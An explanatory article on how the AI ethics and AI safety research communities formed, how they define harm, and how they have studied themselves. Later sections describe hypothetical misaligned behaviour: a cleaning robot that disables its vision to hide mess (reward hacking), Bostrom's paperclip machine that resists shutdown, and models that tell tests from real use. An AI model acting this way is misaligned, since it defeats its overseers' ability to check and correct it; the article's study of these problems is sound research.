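# The research communities that study AI harms, and how generative AI changed them

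## Who studies harms from AI?

Two research communities, usually called AI ethics and AI safety, study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics developed around the study of systems already in use, such as software that some courts consult in sentencing, while AI safety focused on systems more capable than any that existed. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the public access to a technology that worried both communities.

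A public chatbot like ChatGPT shows how their questions differ. An AI ethics researcher would ask whom it treats worse. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists covert racism based on dialect among the documented harms of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so one obvious test is to make the same request in two dialects and compare the answers. The researcher would also ask whose work trained the chatbot, and on what terms. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) points to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Another question is how the chatbot affects people who come to depend on it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites studies in which regular use led in some cases to emotional distress and addictive behaviour.

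An AI safety researcher would start with the dangerous tasks the chatbot can do. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The researcher would also worry about whether people could still correct or switch off a much stronger successor that nobody has built yet. Testing today's model helps less with that worry than one would hope, since models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

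The AI ethics community studies harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The AI safety community studies how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm through loss of human control, misuse or failure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses both names "for the sake of convenience". Many people in AI ethics dislike the label.

Chatbots are a form of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Before 2022, AI ethics researchers mostly studied predictive systems, which score or classify people or cases, such as those that produce risk scores for courts. These researchers tend to take a sociotechnical view, which means they study a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. A sociotechnical study of a court's risk score would examine how often the score is wrong, how judges interpret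 it and whether defendants can contest it.

Alignment, the central term in AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. Which of these it should mean is disputed, and the choice matters because they can conflict. A chatbot that helps its user write a convincing threat does what the user intends, but not what is good. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in AI ethics sometimes use "existential" for a threat to one person or community instead. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, using the word this way at a 2023 summit on AI safety. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

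Both communities became organised fields from the mid-2010s. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace the fields' ideas further back, to sources including technology ethics and safety engineering. Several of the dates below come from Justen's primer for journalists, *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety.

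| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on existential risk from advanced AI |
| 2016 | Researchers report racial bias in sentencing tools; Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a focus of its grants |
| 2018 | FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, meet for the first time |
| 2020 | Google dismisses Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team |
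| 2021 | Senior staff who have left OpenAI found Anthropic, reportedly over safety |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
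| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, without the first edition's coverage of bias and privacy |

### What counts as AI safety?

Both communities want to prevent harm from AI, so AI safety could be defined broadly enough to include work from both. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take this idea seriously. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. This would include studies of racist outputs as well as studies of machines that escape human control. It would still exclude some questions in AI ethics about legitimacy and justice, such as whether a company may legitimately hold a certain kind of power, or what people deserve after an AI system has wronged them.

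Many safety researchers would probably accept the definition if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that these researchers do not use the word that way, and trace the mismatch to two habits.

Some people reserve "safety" for catastrophic harm from future systems, judging by mission statements and influential papers. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A well-known research agenda from 2021 defines the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These descriptions leave bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin, but published research looks rather different. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that only a very small fraction of a large set of AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest mostly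 concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity.

The other approach is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in an engineered system, estimates how likely they are and reduces them. Under this definition, work counts as safety research because of its method, such as checking whether a chatbot's safeguards fail on unusual inputs. That excludes a philosophical argument that capable agents would tend to seek power and a proposal to license very large models, although the people behind both are trying to prevent harm.

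Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want it to explain what unites existing safety research and to help reduce harm. They note that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that apply regardless of the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained such things, so a definition that counts only the instructions as a safety issue splits a single problem.

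To decide what would reduce harm, they compare three imagined research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm each should prevent. The second gives automatic priority to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The restrictions in the second and third can only push aside projects that deserved support on their merits. Without a rule in its favour, they argue, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still rank first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

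That seems right but incomplete, because it assumes that a funder can compare the expected harm from a biased hiring tool with that from an uncontrollable AI. The two communities disagree about that comparison. A shared definition would group their proposals together but wouldn't provide a way to rank them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make specific recommendations, some of which would stand even if the ranking stayed in dispute. They think that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that conferences and journals should publish work on social and catastrophic harms side by side. Where existing conferences and journals can't do this, they think people should start new ones. In their view, governments that want advice on AI safety should hear from experts on both kinds of harm, and safety funders should be open to proposals that don't mention catastrophe.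 Otherwise, two teams could propose much the same experiment on a current model, and the money would go to the team that already believed in the catastrophic framing and wrote its proposal accordingly.

Fearnley and Habli are more worried about broadening the meaning of "safety". In safety science, a system is usually called safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, including systemic injustice or existential risk expands the concept. The case is harder to make for extinction, since death is plainly a harm to health, but Fearnley and Habli rely on the fact that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. They do see benefits in a broader meaning, because a developer then has to specify which harms it has considered. They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US regulator of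 workplace safety having to prevent discrimination and layoffs too.

The disagreement extends to "safetywashing", or presenting something as safety when it isn't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while they resist effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli cite the opposite danger, that once safety is no longer distinguished from other good properties, a company can present a generally better model as a safer one. Both could easily happen. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the wider meaning is progress overall.

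Governments and companies have also been choosing their own definitions. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage and was later vetoed. A chatbot could satisfy either text while failing the other. Leading AI companies' frameworks for when to hold back a model mostly resemble the California bill. According to Silva and Oduro, they converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for racial discrimination. The chip company NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere are exceptions. The UK government made a similar choice when it renamed its institute, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes as a turn towards national security and crime. Bengio and colleagues dropped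 bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from their report to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they intend it to complement assessments that cover the broader concerns.

The choice of definition also affects counts of the field, so two counts of "safety papers" may include rather different research. Silva and Oduro had language models sort tens of thousands of conference papers, and describe the definitions they supplied as their main design decision. They put the reliability of narrow or deployed models in a separate category. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, put robustness under safety and AI governance under ethics, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat governance proposals as a growing part of safety.

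Insiders have also changed how they use the term "AI safety". *Alignment and Safety, part one*, a post by a founding research director of the UK institute, gives one participant's account. People worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems like self-driving cars that crash. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" because the broader term had become too diluted. "AI safety" is now shorthand for the existential kind again, at least some of the time.

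### More than two camps

The open letter of March 2023 drew angry replies from researchers who thought it ignored harms that AI companies were already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) starts from this dispute and argues against two stereotypes. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about social harms, sees their causes as social and dismisses talk of powerful AI as hype. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem and believes the claims about powerful AI.

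The labels are already misleading. "Near-term" poorly describes discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, as does "long-term" for loss of control if it could do serious damage within a decade. The labels "ethics" and "safety" also overlap. Concern for future generations is an ethical position, and a person whom the police stop because of a biased system could reasonably call that a matter of safety.

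Bristow and colleagues think some differences are real. The most basic is probably over how likely AI agents that nobody can control are. Safety researchers generally expect them to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values, with safety researchers leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and ethics researchers towards protecting whoever bears the heaviest burdens now. But most people on both sides think that technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. On other questions, such as whether openly released models are dangerous or whether AI companies hold too much power, many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The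 essay is based on a reading of public debate, not a survey, so its generalisations about each group are informed impressions.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and sorted them into four categories, rather than into ethics and safety: 32 did technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative, meaning work on values and principles. They recruited most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a body meant to bring the ethics and safety communities together, so the sample leans towards people willing to attend a conference with the other community. Relations between the communities vary more elsewhere. Bo and colleagues repeat an earlier list of four ways in which the two deal with each other: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, coexisting in separate compartments, and making critical attempts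 to build bridges.

Journalists and political organisers have proposed other classifications, mostly of people who fight over AI policy. In 2023, Schneier and Sanders described three factions, the "doomsayers", the "reformers" and the "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. They sided largely with the reformers, which explains the unflattering name "doomsayers". Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) also described at least three extremes, including the investor Marc Andreessen's view that everyone should build AI as fast as possible. Justen later added two groups that compete for influence in the Trump administration, a "Tech Right" that opposes regulation and a "MAGA base" that distrusts technology companies. Gage's *The AI Factions* lists six factions, including "AI populists", whose main question is who holds power.

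Most of these people are not researchers. Campaigners want a particular outcome. Nate Soares, who appears in a report by Kaste (2025) for the US broadcaster NPR, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and says time is running out to stop superhuman AI. Many safety researchers share his fear but don't want a halt, and some work for companies that Soares would like to stop. AI companies employ people from both communities, but they also sell the products in question. Justen reports that safety researchers disagree about Anthropic. Some regard it as the cautious developer that might prevent disaster, while others consider it hypocritical. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and with less regulation, dismiss talk of catastrophe as fantasy and argue that delay causes deaths.

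The same person can have several of these roles. Yoshua Bengio does research, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Joy Buolamwini co-wrote a 2018 study of error rates in face analysis and founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign for fairer systems.

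## How did research on deployed systems become a field?

AI ethics became a research field in the mid-2010s, when lawyers, privacy researchers and computer scientists who had been studying unfair software separately began to meet. The concern was much older than the field. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped automate American banking, argued in 1976 that the computer had mostly strengthened whoever already held power. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) describes that argument and an earlier case. From the 1960s, police in Kansas City used a computer to help decide where to send officers. Its data included the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and its use led to heavier surveillance of the city's Black residents.

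Academics had been developing terms for such cases. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other, were studying the political effects of machines well before AI was a commercial product. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin. Some bias exists in society before a system is built, some comes from technical constraints, and some emerges only in use, for example when a system designed for one population is used with another.

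An early measurement came from privacy research. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 names associated with Black or white Americans and recorded the ads Google delivered on two websites. On the site with more ads, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. These ads appeared whether or not the advertiser's database held an arrest record for the name. The advertiser said it had given Google the same text for whole groups of surnames, which left open whether Google's system had picked up a bias from society.

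Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, asked whether US employment law could deal with a hiring model that discriminates without anyone intending it to. If an employer trains a model on its own past hiring decisions, and those decisions were prejudiced, the model will learn the prejudice. Deleting race from the data may not help, because something like a postcode can stand in for it. A rejected applicant can't point to any intent to discriminate, so the best legal hope is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group. But employers can defend such a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and these models are designed to find predictive patterns, so the law would often seem to allow them.

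The law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and saw two schools of thought converging in it. One formed around Nissenbaum at New York University and was philosophical and critical. The other formed around the computer scientist Ed Felten at Princeton and emphasised technical rigour and practical solutions. Grimmelmann also retold the case of St George's, a London hospital whose medical school had a program that copied the judgements of its admissions staff. The program matched the staff's decisions, which had been racist and sexist, 90% to 95% of the time.

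### From a workshop to two conferences

In December 2014, Solon Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt ran a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, at a large machine learning conference in Montreal now known as NeurIPS. (Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from data.) In the announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers responded to a White House report from that year, which had warned that decisions informed by big data could discriminate unintentionally. They asked how a model could stay accurate without discriminating, and how outsiders could test whether an existing model complied with a policy. They hoped some of these problems would "lend themselves to novel computational solutions". Emphasising computational solutions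 was a good way to interest computer scientists, but the field's own researchers later made it one of their main criticisms.

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was writing a book on the subject, described the day on the blog mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). One pair of researchers had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the "men" far more ads about jobs paying over $200,000. The ads were for career coaching, so perhaps the advertisers thought men were more likely to buy it. Another team proposed ranking men and women separately and then comparing each person's position within their own group, which O'Neil recognised as a more mathematical form of affirmative action. Felten and a colleague suggested encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same rule to everybody. This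 would expose a court that applied different rules to two defendants, but it wouldn't show whether the rule itself was fair.

More workshops followed at other computer science conferences. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) wrote in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that the subject had grown from a trickle of papers into a major subfield within two years, although they thought its basic science was still at an early stage.

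The workshop's organisers and their allies launched a stand-alone conference, FAT*, at New York University in February 2018. They expected over 450 people for a programme of 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, according to the conference's press release (FAT*, 2018). Latanya Sweeney and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave the keynotes. Prizes went to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a model must lose to be fair and to a case study of a tool that scored calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. One of the programme's chairs praised the case study for combining statistics with social context. Google and Facebook were among the funders.

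Three weeks earlier, a different group had met in New Orleans for the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Registration sold out at more than 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). AIES had ties to AI safety from the start. Its *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as sponsors, alongside IBM and DeepMind. The opening event on its *Panels* page is a public discussion of superhuman intelligence. The organisers listed value alignment as a concern, together with bias, regulation and lost jobs.

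FAT* joined the ACM in 2019 and became FAccT just after its 2020 meeting. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's account, describes that meeting's new tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and its CRAFT sessions, where people could criticise the field's blind spots. A member of one track's committee explained the new tracks in a mailing-list notice, *Look out for the FAT 2020 CfP*. According to the notice, the conference had mainly combined computer science and law, and critics from other disciplines had persuaded its organisers that fairness would take more than "a computational tweak".

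The conference also grew a great deal. It received a record 812 submissions in 2025 and accepted 218, according to the programme chairs' report, ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025). Plenty of research on fairness appears elsewhere. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) sampled 1,570 papers from two general databases as well as the two conferences.

### Institutes and campaigners

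Universities and companies employ many of the researchers who publish at conferences, and a few small institutes have had an outsized role in taking the work to governments and the public.

The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society, an independent nonprofit in New York, in 2014. It employs social scientists, who often study a system by talking to the people living or working under it. Alex Rosenblat, for instance, studied how Uber's app manages drivers who have no human boss. The same people are often involved in both institutes and conferences. ACM FAccT, for example, lists boyd as a general chair of its 2019 meeting, affiliated with Microsoft Research.

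The AI Now Institute focuses more on policy. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who both worked for technology companies at the time, founded it at New York University in 2017. It later left the university and became an independent nonprofit. Its early annual reports recommended, among other things, that agencies handling matters like criminal justice and welfare stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. More recently, it has concentrated on the power of a few large technology companies.

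The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016, is the closest of these organisations to a campaign group. It uses film and poetry alongside research, collects accounts from people who say an AI system has harmed them, and has pressed US agencies to stop using face recognition on travellers and taxpayers.

In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The institute has its own board but remains part of the foundation. It researches policy and consults the public. For its Citizens' Biometrics Council, it had a group of ordinary people question experts on technologies such as face recognition and then write recommendations. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after leaving Google.

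### The wave of ethics principles

While researchers were organising, many companies and governments were writing principles for AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 such documents, most of them published after 2016, for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and coded each one to see which values came up.

| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
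| --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The documents also agreed less than the counts suggest, because they differed over what a principle meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. A company could promise fairness without deciding whether it meant equal error rates for different groups or a right to appeal, and it would face no consequences if it provided neither.

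Brent Mittelstadt developed this objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) by comparing AI with medicine, where a short list of principles does seem to guide practice. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. They also use tested methods to turn principles into decisions, and they can lose their licence. AI developers mostly have none of this, and their first duty is often to an employer.

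There is a little experimental evidence on the same point. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Showing some participants the ACM's code of ethics and telling them to consider it made no significant difference to their answers. But these participants saw a general code only briefly, so the result is weak evidence about a company that builds its principles into training and promotion.

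The documents probably changed little by themselves, but some later influenced law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is enforced with fines, refers in its preamble to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

### How the field has studied itself

The field's work on accountability had a similar weakness. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Four Years of FAccT* that papers on the subject mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, which companies would use to govern themselves, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it.

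Laufer and colleagues read and coded all 224 papers and extended abstracts from FAccT's first four years, 2018 to 2021. A paper could have several topics. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, while transparency and accountability, the other two words in the conference's name, each featured in 26%. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. About 61% of papers were in science and engineering and 30% in the humanities, social sciences and arts. A computer analysis of the vocabulary gave similar results, with fairness and machine learning dominant but law, social science and ethics becoming more common.

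Only 23 papers used original real-world data. Another 75 used ready-made data sets. Three of these appeared repeatedly, namely Adult Income, German Credit and COMPAS, which contains the court risk scores behind a well-known dispute over racial bias. Researchers use shared data sets because they are free and make it possible to compare methods, but a field that relies on a handful of them may learn more about those data sets than about the systems people face.

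They also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Because the response rate was 6.5%, the answers are more useful as a list of complaints than as a measure of how common each complaint is. Respondents rated work on new algorithms highly for intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society. Several worried about the influence of technology companies. One described a split between people who see incremental change as progress and people who think only revolutionary change is meaningful. Some with technical backgrounds felt that others at the conference despised engineers. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

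Birhane and colleagues asked whether the literature deals with real systems and the people they harm. They assessed 526 papers from FAccT and AIES over the same four years, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each. They classed a paper as concrete if it was grounded in an existing application or in particular people, and as abstract if it kept to thought experiments, universal principles or mathematics without that context.

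By this test, 52% of the papers were concrete, so discussion of real uses was common in the field. The share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. All of the increase came from AIES, where the share rose from 38% to 64%. FAccT's share was 56% in 2018 and 54% in 2021.

The results on affected groups were worse. About 40% of papers mentioned no impact on any person or group, and another 31% mentioned one only weakly, perhaps in passing. Most of that 31% didn't name the groups they had in mind. The share of papers that engaged substantially with unequal impacts also rose, from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

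Birhane and colleagues found that many papers used the COMPAS data to make predictions of reoffending fairer without asking why police arrest some people more often, or whether a better score would help marginalised groups. This criticism seems strong for papers that claim to help with criminal justice, but weaker for those that only needed an example. A proof that two definitions of fairness conflict, for instance, may be useful to a court even if it never mentions a defendant. Birhane and colleagues would reply that abstraction lets researchers skip the questions that matter most to defendants.

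Their standard also depends on political judgments. They labelled a small number of papers "inadequate", including one about a model that would help the Los Angeles City Attorney's office prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again. The paper discussed equity in the model's predictions, but in their view it neglected the racism of the surrounding institutions. Pairs of annotators agreed almost perfectly on the three measures they checked, so they applied the scheme consistently, but people with other views of criminal justice might have wanted a different scheme.

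Besides relying on a few data sets, FAccT's studies draw mostly on people from Western countries. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, checked where the people in these studies came from. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a common description of the people psychologists tend to study.) They began with 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that had human participants or data about people from identifiable countries. Of these, 63% used only Americans and 84% used only people from Western countries, compared with 76% at CHI, a large conference on how people interact with computers.

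"Participants" is slightly misleading, since 90 of the 128 papers used only existing data and recruited nobody. Septiandri and colleagues also counted a data set again each time a paper used it, so 13 papers on the 1,000 people in German Credit added 13,000 participants. Their figure of 93.6% for Americans' share of all participants comes from counting this way. The share of papers is a more reliable measure, although it covers less than a third of the proceedings. The classification they used puts Japan and South Korea outside the West, so "Western" doesn't simply mean rich and democratic.

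Septiandri and colleagues recommend that researchers collect more data from under-represented populations. Their evidence that this would make datasets less Western is thin, because data that researchers had gathered themselves was only slightly less Western and the difference was not statistically significant. A US-only study can still be about marginalized people, and many of the papers on American data looked specifically at Black, Hispanic or Native American people.

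In the most recent self-study, *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) asked the community what it wanted. They started with a session at the 2025 conference in Athens, where three pairs of people wrote 33 statements such as "FAccT should have poster sessions". Dudy and colleagues then put these on Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements. By the deadline, 128 people took part. After dropping two unintelligible entries, the researchers had 59 statements and 4,481 votes.

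The voters were self-selected. Invitations went out through the community's mailing list and Slack, whose general channel had 1,966 members, and people voted anonymously, so nobody can tell how well the voters represent FAccT as a whole. The six people at the first session also strongly influenced the agenda, particularly because earlier statements collected more votes. About a third of all votes were passes.

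Within those limits, 89% agreed that FAccT should be an open and welcoming community. Smaller majorities said that it was US-centric in its content and attendees (59%) and that it should not be centred on Western narratives (53%). Voters liked some practical remedies, such as lower prices for people from poorer countries (68%), but were less sure about others, such as making the conference multilingual.

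The FAccT community was divided over corporate sponsorship. At the conference's town hall that year, someone who raised concerns about corporate funding got a standing ovation, but in the online vote, 34% wanted FAccT to refuse sponsorship from big corporations and 43% did not. A proposal to take only the minimum the conference needs to operate got 38% in favour and 28% against. A clear majority, 72%, rejected ending financial support for attendees as a way to need less sponsorship.

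## How did research on advanced AI become a field?

AI ethics developed around universities and their conferences, but research on advanced AI began mostly outside them, among people worried about a technology that didn't exist yet. Wang finds the same worry much earlier, in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

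In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. According to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that aligning such machines with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that. It was the first organisation to work on the problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and spent about five years on mathematical questions, such as how an idealised agent should make decisions. It has since turned mainly to campaigning.

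Yudkowsky's writing for the public probably mattered more than the mathematics. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts about human reasoning, morality and AI. These led to LessWrong, a community blog for "rationalists", who try to reason with fewer biases. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say they decided to join the field because of his writings, which include a very long Harry Potter fan fiction.

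The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran until it closed in 2024. James Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of that paid for the institute. In the profile *the misfit prodigy*, Bostrom describes it as "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions. These included what Ough calls "our direst perils" in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

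Bostrom had already popularised the field's best-known thought experiment in a 2003 paper. A very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including whatever people need to stay alive. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its goal takes no account of them. Bostrom developed the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

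In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico for academics and people from AI companies. It produced an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter was mild enough for mainstream computer scientists to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point. The conference also helped bring in Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest donor.

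### A philosophical worry as five engineering problems

Bostrom's arguments suggested few experiments that computer scientists could run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed some. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example. They left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it too speculative.

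| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone |
| Safe exploration | It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
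| Distributional shift | It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designer has given the robot the wrong goal. Oversight is difficult when the designer could recognise the right behaviour but can't practically check it often. With exploration and distributional shift, the goal may be fine, but the robot does damage while it is learning or because it hasn't learned enough about the place where it works.

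Side effects show how hard these problems are. Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. If it is rewarded only for moving the box, it will knock over the vase to save a second. The designer could subtract some reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything in an office that it shouldn't harm.

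Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room's present state is from its starting state. This protects the vase, but it also gives the robot a reason to stop an office worker from moving a chair, since that changes the room too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so the robot isn't penalized when the worker moves the chair. But "doing nothing" is difficult to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how the robot represents the room, since a spinning fan could be represented as unchanging or as constantly changing.

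Another option is to penalise influence, so that the robot avoids carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence is "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state. Roughly, this is how precisely the agent can control what happens. But an agent can have a large effect with little precision. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A naive penalty could even lead the robot to smash the vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

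Amodei and colleagues presented these proposals as preliminary, and none solved the problem, but they were specific enough to test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from the AI company DeepMind, turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds, including one in which an agent should reach its destination without changing anything irreversibly. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designer cared about. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the omission. Inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete, did somewhat better, avoiding side effects "to some degree" according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021).

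*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits Amodei and colleagues with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. That seems right for Bostrom's paperclip machine, whose harms are side effects on an enormous scale. But the machine also resists being switched off, and Amodei and colleagues mention the shutdown problem only briefly. Their version of the concern was easier to accept, partly because an engineer who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still want a robot that didn't break things.

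### University centres and company teams

In the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. One line of work there studies a robot that has to help its user achieve a goal that only the user knows. The robot learns about the goal by watching what the user does. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept being shut down, because a user reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something the user wouldn't like. The argument weakens if the robot becomes confident that it knows better than the user.

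FHI researchers also took up the politics of advanced AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began there in 2018 and became independent in 2021. It works on non-technical questions, such as how governments should respond if companies or countries race to build powerful systems.

Meanwhile, AI companies were hiring safety researchers. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, could offer more computing power and research time than a university. In 2017, researchers from both companies trained software agents using human judgements. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the agent learned from many such choices what to aim for. This partly addressed the oversight problem, since people had to judge only a small share of what the agent did. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

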